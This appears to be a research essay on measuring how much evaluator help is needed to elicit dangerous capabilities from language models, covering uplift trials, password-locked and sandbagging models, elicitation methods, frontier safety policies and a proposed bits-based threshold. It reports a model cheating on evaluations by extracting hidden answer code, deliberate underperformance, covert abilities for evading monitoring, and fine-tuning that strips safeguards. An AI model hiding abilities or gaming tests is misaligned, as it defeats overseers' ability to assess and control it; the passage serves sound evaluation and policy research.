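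Random assignment makes this kind of comparison more reliable because differences in skill tend to even out between the groups. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the leading language models of the time, without safety filters. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had taken the same four-hour course on using language models before the assignment, and the assessors didn't know who was in which group.

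In the terms of the hacking test, the internet is the baseline, the course is a fixed amount of help, and only access to the models varies. The formula for the value of a prompt can then give the value of access:

log2( success rate with the models / success rate without them )

Four of the people with the models (5.2%) and five of those without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates, 0.79, corresponds to −0.3 bits, but the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 1.4 bits, which is compatible with anything from a large loss to a moderate gain. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, or 0.5 bits, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.4 bits.

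A success rate near 5% makes it hard to detect an effect, so Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the people with models reached the step than of those without. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial measured how much the models helped these users, who often struggled to get accurate answers from them. A skilled user might have gained more. The models are also more than a year old, so the small effect is weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would help.

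*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists other trials, some with no significant effect and others with increases of 1.7 to 4.16 times. Their tasks range from written plans to laboratory work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such figures directly.

A trial can also vary which model people use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study that gave novices either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, under an alias. The report concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. But everyone in the study had a model, so it can't measure how much either model helps compared with having none. It also had too few participants to show a statistically significant difference between the two.

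### Models with a known hidden ability

In all these tests, the evaluator doesn't know in advance how well the model can do the task. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using password-locked models, which do a task well when the prompt contains a certain password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. They can use the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then measure how much of it other methods recover without the password.

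Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if it shows that ability in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words, a request to act like a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not. Conditional description length can replace the judgment of what is "reasonable" with a number, the bits needed to encode the prompt using the model's predictions. The dictionary takes many bits with a model that hasn't learned French, but far fewer with one that has already learned the words, because it can predict most of the dictionary.

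The experiments covered programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. The difference is probably smaller when measured in bits. Choosing among four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so 300 answers come to about 600 bits, and a single page of code could easily contain that much.

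The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Answers from a weaker model recovered only part of the performance, however many were used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers, worked when the locked model's starting answers were good enough. It did badly in mathematics, where the model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

In the UK AI Security Institute exercise, a red team prepared five models, two of which had a hidden ability. The testers judged one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when they could train them. They stayed 95% confident that a harmless small model had a hidden ability, partly because it did worse than they had expected.

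Later analysis showed that one correct demonstration would have brought out the full performance of both models that were hiding abilities. The demonstration raised one model's score on hacking tasks by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Either the demonstration taught the model something new or the password didn't bring out everything the model could do. The password score is therefore better evidence of the model's minimum ability than of its maximum.

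Harmless models sometimes improved too, including by 10 points on one science test. At noughts and crosses, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always made the same moves, so the models could win by copying the demonstration, which is like reformatting the pasted laboratory protocol.

### What different methods recovered

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities, but pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction could not. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

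Niyigaba and colleagues later tested several methods on the same kinds of model. Some were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning training had disrupted their internal processing on the hidden subject. Each kind had a base version and an instruction-following version. The table gives their accuracy after elicitation.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
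|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

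No method was best on all four models, so an evaluator needs to try several. On the locked base model, an evaluator whose only method was fine-tuning all the weights would have reported 28%, about half of what five examples in the prompt recovered.

Le and colleagues got better results with a different change to the model's internal activity. They set one measured quantity, at a few layers, to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and full performance. Random changes of the same size failed. Fine-tuning did equally well in their experiments, unlike in the table, so its results depend on how it is done.

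The method needs only two to five pairs of examples of the model behaving honestly and dishonestly. For the password-locked models, the honest examples came from runs with the password, so an evaluator without it would need another source. The experiment still shows that the ability was intact. On circuit-broken models, the method didn't restore coherent answers.

An evaluator can use locked models to test the whole procedure for dividing credit between the model and the person eliciting the ability. On a locked model, excess description length should follow the pattern expected of a latent ability. On a weaker model that never had the ability, the procedure should show that the model had to learn it from the help it was given. If the two results look alike, the procedure can't support a claim about an unknown model.

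### A short password can be impossible to find

A password of eight characters, each picked at random from 64, contains 8 × 6 = 48 bits. Someone who has the model and the password can use the hidden ability in full, so C(T_δ | θ) is at most 48 bits plus the length of a standard script. By this measure, nearly all of the ability is in the model.

An evaluator who doesn't know the password faces 2^48 possibilities. At a thousand guesses a second, finding it would take about 4,500 years on average.

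Fine-tuning can succeed without the password because it changes the weights that make the model depend on the password. A demonstration of 1,000 bits is about 20 times as long as the password, but an evaluator can write one without knowing the password. The shortest help that works can therefore be much shorter than the shortest help anyone can find.

Such a way around the password may not always exist. If the weights contained the information only in encrypted form, as in the lock-and-key example, training would have to find the key or supply the information. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning becomes less reliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but the model learns nothing from it if every attempt fails.

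How much a failed search shows depends on its chance of success if the ability were there. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden ability. A million random guesses would find the 48-bit password with a probability of about one in 280 million, so their failure leaves the suspicion at 10%. If fine-tuning had instead recovered the ability in nine out of ten comparable test models, and then failed on this one, the suspicion should fall to

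(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

That figure is only as reliable as the comparison with the test models. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both warn that an ability researchers hid on purpose may be easier to bring out than one hidden for other reasons. In a small experiment by Greenblatt's group, models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many examples to bring it out as models that learned to hide it later. An evaluator who reports that an ability is absent should therefore state which methods failed and how often those methods recovered a known ability from each kind of test model.

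## How safety policies now treat the evaluator's help

The largest AI companies judge whether a model is dangerous using a frontier safety policy, a public document in which the developer names the abilities that call for stronger safeguards. A finding that a model needs at most 5,600 bits of help to pass a hacking test doesn't show by itself that the model is dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve frontier safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine and commitments about elicitation in seven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

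The policies change often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its list on 2 December. Meta has replaced its earlier framework with a second version under a new name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, but the company was revising it by August. METR quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

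### Whose help the thresholds assume

Most thresholds name a kind of user, and some also name a baseline. These are the main ones for biological and chemical weapons:

| Threshold | Who uses the model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The best AI models of 2023 |
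| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody if the model can run the equipment itself | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most specific about what the model has to replace. Its novel-weapons threshold applies if the model would let a team do without a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds in the world. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers both state and non-state actors and separates high-skill from low-skill ones. Meta's test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it might not have applied if the attacker could use other tools instead. The test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute", so a large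 enough advantage over other tools could be sufficient, though Meta doesn't put a number on "substantially".

The table describes the person who would make the weapon, but a different person may write the prompt. A novice with an undergraduate degree can download a prompt that took a team of experts months to find. An evaluator who lets only novices write prompts would miss this route, and one who uses an expert's prompt needs to ask whether a novice could obtain it. Specifying the user therefore doesn't determine how much help to allow.

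Anthropic's threshold for automated research raises a different problem because the company's own staff supply the help. The threshold applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is one of the few numerical limits in these policies. Under Levin's measure, a fivefold increase in computation counts as about 2.3 bits, but the threshold doesn't limit how many instructions or tools the staff may write for the models beforehand.

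The same threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff or computing power. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one year. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only keeps progress at its usual speed. Its reason is that progress at that speed might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of an acceleration. That is sensible, but it means a model can contribute a great deal and stay below the threshold. For example, if other sources of progress shrank so much that a year without AI tools would bring only a 3-fold gain, tools that restored the usual 9-fold gain wouldn't cross it. When progress does double, the company still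 has to divide the credit between the models and everything else. Lewontin's objection applies if better models make extra staff and computing power more useful.

### Which methods evaluators must use

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a 6-fold safety buffer between the tested models and dangerous ones. In October 2024, the company replaced both numbers with general requirements, including one to match the effort it expected from adversaries. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right size for the buffer.

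Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and the current text doesn't prescribe an elicitation method. The company promises to "put significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish the results. It also says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Under OpenAI's more detailed framework, tests should approximate what the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model. Evaluators use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the research areas in which it is still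 developing elicitation techniques, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch.

The post also quotes OpenAI's statement that it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Similarly, 5,600 bits is only an upper bound on the help needed to pass the hacking test, since a better evaluator might get the model to pass with far fewer.

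Google DeepMind aims to give models suitable scaffolding so that its tests also cover systems other people are likely to build with them. Meta assesses risk with "maximum elicitation in mind", normally on a version without safety measures. But Meta says this means testing the model with the scaffolding and tools available in the planned deployment, so the maximum depends on how it intends to release the model. A later release can require a new report if it adds tools that substantially increase what the model can do.

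None of these rules sets an upper limit on the evaluator's help. OpenAI's comes closest, because an evaluator who gives more help than the imagined adversary could supply is no longer approximating that adversary. Two evaluators could still disagree about whether the adversary could write 40 worked examples.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Appendix 3.2 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluators to minimize the risk of eliciting too little capability and of being deceived by the model, for example by using prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and extra computing time. At a minimum, elicitation has to match what realistic misusers could manage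 and how people are expected to use the model.

The word "realistic" prevents evaluators from assuming that attackers are incompetent. It does less to stop them from giving the model too much help, because the requirement is only a minimum. The Code also requires developers to define "measurable" levels of risk, as METR notes, but a developer can meet this requirement with a test score, without measuring how much help went into it.

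A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says it considers a company the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. This rule does set a threshold for how much outside work makes another company responsible, but it measures that work in compute.

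If the developer of the model in the hacking test trained it on 4 trillion tokens, a third of that compute would be enough to train it on about 1.3 trillion more. The 40 worked examples contain 26,000 tokens, including the flawed programs, so the evaluator would have to train the model on them about 51 million times to become a provider. The solutions would still contain only 4,800 bits of information.

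The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. A company could become a provider by using half of the original compute to train the model on medieval poetry, without making the model better at hacking. A 20-page prompt containing a complete method of attack uses no training compute. Anthropic's old 1% rule had a similar weakness as a minimum, because an evaluator could have met it by training the model on the same 40 examples 1.5 million times.

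However, the Commission's rule assigns legal duties rather than measuring ability. Compute works well for assigning duties because a company can calculate it from its own records before anyone knows what the modified model can do. A count in bits needs a declared task, a target score and an agreed way of encoding the help, so it would be a poor basis for deciding which companies have to comply. It would be more useful for deciding whether a modification taught the model something dangerous.

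### How much elicitation developers do and disclose

Meta has made the clearest promise about disclosure. It says its reports will give details about elicitation, the time and resources spent, and the access that internal and external evaluators had. If Meta fully keeps this promise, an outsider could begin to estimate the evaluator's help in bits, but would also need the prompts and training examples, or at least their compressed lengths.

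There is evidence that developers have sometimes elicited too little. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons before it answers, and best-of-N, where the evaluator keeps the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. But leaving out best-of-N can matter a lot for a model that rarely succeeds on the first attempt, because an attacker who can reliably check the results can make many attempts.

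Critics have also accused developers of testing weaker models than they release. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models for misuse, but the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model. The newspaper also reported that safety tests often use an earlier checkpoint than the released one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that companies that skip fine-tuning may underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the released models. If true, that answers the complaint about checkpoints but not the one about fine-tuning.

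Standard tests of research ability have become less useful because the newest models get nearly full marks. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly hard and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It based this judgment mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

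A staff survey also doesn't separate the model's contribution from the engineer's. An engineer who finds a model useful may be choosing suitable tasks for it, explaining them well and discarding bad results. Another engineer may call the same model useless because they give it less help. Neither answer shows how well the model would do with a known amount of help, unless someone records what help each engineer gave.

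Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, so it may be premature to talk about auditing them. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the point also applies to elicitation. A claim like "We elicited the model thoroughly" is hard to refute. If a company instead reported that "no prompt of under 1,000 bits that we tried got above 35%", another team would at least know what to look for.

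### What outside evaluators can see

An outside team with enough access could check a developer's elicitation by trying to do better. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could use the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR instructions for setting up OpenAI's own coding software and answered a questionnaire. This access is useful because a tester who sees only the public product may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, and without the reasoning it is harder to tell whether a model solved a problem or found the answer somewhere.

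METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include fine-tuning. A team that can only send prompts can't train the model on a correct demonstration, and such training would have exposed both hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise.

METR also had trouble interpreting its results because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. METR believes the wording of the evaluator's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the evaluator's help includes more than explaining the task, which can raise the score, because the prompt can also change the score by making cheating more or less likely.

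Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its summary. For a later study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR had much more access to internal information, but Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

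Anthropic said the reason was to protect its technical secrets. Any measure of help faces this difficulty, because developers shouldn't publish a prompt or training set that brings out a dangerous ability. A length in bits would reveal far less than the prompt itself. Readers would still have to trust whoever calculated it, so the outside evaluator needs to see the material even if nobody else does.

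Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that matters for judging the risk. The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it elicits too little of the model's capability and concludes that the model hasn't, that part of the policy doesn't require an outsider to check the conclusion, although the trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at any time.

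### When the safety case rests on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much can depend on an estimate of ability. It covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as well as automated research and weapons. The first claim in the misalignment argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities to act without being detected. Later claims concern the chance that the models are misaligned and the safeguards that might stop them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that Anthropic formalised this argument more than the other two, which are the ones closer to the thresholds in the table. (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* puts the whole report at 186 pages.)

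In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

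Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It is therefore informed criticism of an argument, and the reviewers didn't test the models again for it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything.

If limited ability is the main reason for thinking that the risk is low, the strength of the elicitation matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% suspicion that a model has strong covert abilities, and tests find none. If the tests would have revealed such abilities nine times in ten, the suspicion falls to

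(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

If they would have revealed them only three times in ten, it falls to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 23%.

The test report would look the same in both cases, but the remaining suspicion is more than five times as high in the second. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

In a misuse test, the evaluator's prompt stands in for an attacker's. A misaligned model would act without an attacker, so in a misalignment test the evaluator's instructions stand in for the model's motive. A short instruction to act covertly is therefore reasonable help. A detailed plan for evading the company's monitoring is harder to justify, unless the model could have produced the plan itself. The evaluator can check this by asking the model for a plan separately, though a model that is hiding its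 abilities might not cooperate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two careful groups with much of the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

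### No unit for too much help

The policies push evaluators towards stronger elicitation, which is right if the main danger is missing an ability. But they leave open how much elicitation is enough. In the invented results for the hacking test, the model scored 35% with an 800-bit prompt, and 62% with the prompt and fine-tuning on 40 examples, 5,600 bits in all. If a policy required safeguards at 60%, an evaluator who used only the prompt would clear the model and one who also fine-tuned it would not, though both could claim to have matched a realistic attacker.

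The policies describe the attacker's education, budget and tools, but they don't state how many bits of instructions, examples and selection an evaluator may add before a success no longer counts against the model. Everyone involved would probably agree that pasting a complete laboratory protocol into the prompt is too much help.

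## Writing a capability threshold in bits

A safety policy could state its limit on the evaluator's help as a number. Adding a limit on computation to the idea of (b, δ)-adaptability from Vergara-Browne and colleagues gives a draft rule:

> A model crosses the threshold if it can reach a score of δ on a dangerous task with at most b bits of help and at most t units of computation.

The draft threshold is built from Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, and no company or regulator has adopted it. They saw no principled way to pick a single pair of values for b and δ, so they studied the whole curve. A policy has to pick values because it requires stronger safeguards only on one side of the threshold.

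The draft includes t because a small amount of help can do almost anything with unlimited computation. If public data don't count as help, a few thousand bits of code could download much of the web, train a new model on it and improve that model against a checker until it passed. The code would never use the model under evaluation, so every model would cross the threshold, even one with random weights.

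The hacking test has a simpler loophole, because a program of a few hundred bits can try every possible code. This takes about 305 hours per exercise if one chip checks a million codes a second. If t is 100 hours on one chip for the whole test, the expected number of exercises the program solves is about one-third.

### Setting the numbers from a threat scenario

A policy writer has to choose the numbers with a particular attacker in mind. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one used to test OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. This attacker knows machine learning, collects specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a million dollars would set t at about 330,000 chip-hours.

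*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes a much weaker attacker, who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, no laboratory and only a commercial model to query. Neither scenario includes a value for b.

For the hacking test, suppose the attacker is a small criminal group with one competent programmer and a few hundred dollars. The numbers might then be:

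- **b = 10,000 bits.** A page of 500 words is about 650 tokens, or 2,100 bits at 3.2 bits per token. This b allows the programmer nearly five pages of original material.
- **t = 100 chip-hours**, or $300 of computing, for training and all attempts.
- **δ = 60%**, the existing pass mark.

The right δ depends on how many failures the attacker can tolerate. A group that needs to break into only one of 20 networks will succeed 88% of the time even if each attempt has a 10% chance. An attack in which all five steps must work succeeds only 8% of the time if each step has a 60% chance, and 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance. A policy writer might therefore set a low δ for opportunistic crime and a high one for each step of making a weapon.

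If a public checker picked the best attempts in the hacking test, 5,600 of the 6,000 bits of help count towards b, well under the limit of 10,000. The 1,600 attempts count towards t instead, and they all fit within its limit, which allows nearly four minutes for each.

With 5,600 bits of help, the model scored 62 out of 100, so it appears to cross the threshold. But a model with a true score just under 60% would score 62 or more about 38% of the time. To show a crossing with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need a score of at least 69 out of 100, or 62% on about 1,600 exercises. If b is 1,000, the best score so far is 35%, from the prompt alone, so there is no evidence of a crossing.

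There is also an upper limit on b. Suppose a free scanner and an older model can reach 60% with 9,000 bits of help. If b were 10,000, every new model would count as dangerous, even one that adds nothing, because the same help would reach 60% with the older tools alone. The policy writer therefore has to test the baseline tools first and set b below the length of the shortest help that works with them.

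### What the threshold would do better

A threshold in bits applies to prompts and fine-tuning alike. Rules based on training compute can miss small but effective changes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If each example were 100 tokens of ordinary text, the ten would total about 3,200 bits. They would count the same towards b as a prompt of that length, and the training would count towards t.

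Using b and t together also distinguishes abilities that can spread by copying from those that take more effort:

| | Little computation | A lot of computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Few bits** | Anyone with the model can paste in the prompt | Anyone who can pay for the computing can repeat the work |
| **Many bits** | Someone has to write or obtain a long body of help | An organisation has to supply both, unless someone shares the result |

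The 800-bit prompt from the hacking test would fit in a forum post, and nobody could withdraw it once people had copied it. Donoway and colleagues suggest that when an ability needs few bits but a lot of compute, compute may be the main remaining barrier.

Sharing can move an ability from the bottom row to the top. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Anyone else needs only a link to use one. If someone publishes an adapter that makes a model dangerous, the bits a newcomer still has to supply fall almost to zero, and a company would need to reconsider its result.

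Another advantage is that anyone who finds a model crossing the threshold can prove it by handing over the help they gave the model. A regulator can test the model with that help on fresh exercises, measure the help's length and check the score, without having to decide whether the elicitation was "reasonable".

### Releasing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them and nobody can withdraw the copies, so the decision to release has to allow for help that people invent later. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a published test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt. Such software becomes free help once someone publishes it, so a developer should set b for an open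 release well above what attackers can supply today.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging a release by how much the weights add, which in practice means comparing the model with what attackers already have. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold. Compared with other open models, it seemed to add a little in biology without substantially advancing what such models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

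This was close to a comparison at a fixed b and t, although Wallace and colleagues didn't count the bits. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated the baseline. That would make gpt-oss's contribution look larger than it was, which is the safer error. Missing some of gpt-oss's own ability would make its contribution look smaller.

Developers can also try to make a dangerous ability harder to add. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with small models, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of the training text, and regularly included a training step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers the model needed to match one trained on unfiltered text. The largest model, with about 1 billion parameters,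 needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest, although the suppression step was set to be weaker in the largest.

This measure resembles the draft threshold, with a target loss in place of δ and training tokens in place of help. But a count of tokens doesn't separate b from t. The medical papers came from a public collection, so an attacker needs only a few bits to specify the collection and how much of it to use. If the public data themselves don't count toward b, the suppression barely changed b and raised t about 20-fold.

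Training on 2.09 million tokens would still take only about half a minute on one data-centre chip, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The suppression would matter much more if the attacker had to write the text, because at 4 bits per token the help would grow from 400,000 bits to more than 8 million.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar gap between bits and cost. The team filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, but that attack took only 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to find suitable training data would hinder attackers.

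The filtered models also did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. If text found by web search doesn't count as help from the person, the person may need to supply only a short query. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same passage without the model, so the model would add little.

Most open-weight models have no published results to compare with such a threshold. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing it.

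### Showing that a model is below the threshold

Every measured length is only an upper bound, so an evaluator can prove that a model has crossed the threshold but not that it hasn't. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a fundamental limit of all capability tests, which can't establish that a model lacks a capability.

With a time limit, an exhaustive search is possible in theory. The evaluator could run every program of up to b bits and stop each one when it reached the limit t. If b is 20, there are about 2 million programs to run. If b is 10,000, the number of programs has more than 3,000 digits.

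A threshold based only on test scores has the same weakness, though. Evaluators of misuse also only need to search better than the attackers, not perfectly. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or abilities. If the weights are public, attackers are also in nearly the same position as the evaluators.

Evaluators can make a negative result more informative by comparing models at the same budget. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one way to do this. Evaluators train a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps, then divide the model's score by the score it gets when all its parameters are trained. They repeat this on control models that researchers believe don't have the behaviour being tested for.

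Suppose training 0.1% of the parameters gives a score of 30% and training all of them gives 60%, a ratio of 0.5. If the control models have a ratio of 0.1, the tested model probably already had much of the behaviour. A ratio no higher than the controls' would be some evidence that it did not.

A policy should therefore require stronger safeguards when a model crosses the threshold, but it shouldn't treat a failure to find a crossing as proof that the model is safe. A company could also test its search on locked models with a known hidden ability and report how often the search succeeded.

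### Harm, money and skill

The number of bits in a prompt doesn't depend on how much harm it can do. A prompt for forging parking permits and a prompt for designing a toxin could both be 500 bits long. The task and the target score are the parts of the threshold that represent harm, so they need to be chosen carefully. But as *FUSE* points out, a capability test doesn't measure actual harm, which also depends on the user's intent, where the model is deployed and any filters on its output.

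The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard the information was to find. The answer to one yes-or-no question might take a laboratory a year to find, but it is only 1 bit. The 40 worked examples in the hacking test might come from an exercise book or from months of original research. The limit t covers computation but not the effort of finding the information, so an evaluator should report that effort separately.

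Skill is harder to account for, because a security expert might write the 800-bit prompt from memory in ten minutes, while a novice might never manage it. In theory, the evaluator could treat the expert's knowledge as one of the free tools, but nobody can load a person's memory into a program to measure how much it shortens the help. Wallace and colleagues had a related problem with gpt-oss, because building some of their training datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has.

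The threshold is most useful for deciding what someone would have to give a novice, since anyone can copy a written prompt. It works less well for attackers who are already experts, and a trial with experts would be more informative in that case. Even for novices, a package of 5,600 bits is useless if they can't run it, so someone should check that they can install the software and follow the instructions.

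### Gaming the list of free tools

Whether a model appears to cross the threshold can depend entirely on what the policy leaves out of the bit count. In the hacking test, counting the 40 flawed programs from the public collection would raise the total from 5,600 to 35,600 bits. If b is 10,000, the model would then no longer appear to cross the threshold, even with the same score.

Scripts cause a similar problem. The scripts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to run their methods range from 2,080 to 8,376 bits. If b were 5,000, the longest script would exceed it before the evaluator had added any help. But if no scripts were counted, an evaluator could hide the answers in one.

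A company that wants its model to look safe would count everything it could as help, while a critic might count as little as possible. An independent body could prevent this by publishing a dated list of free data and software before testing starts and requiring the baseline to use the same list. Evaluators should also give the total with and without any disputed item, so that readers can see when the verdict depends on it, as it does with the 40 programs.

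### Attackers who can supply many bits

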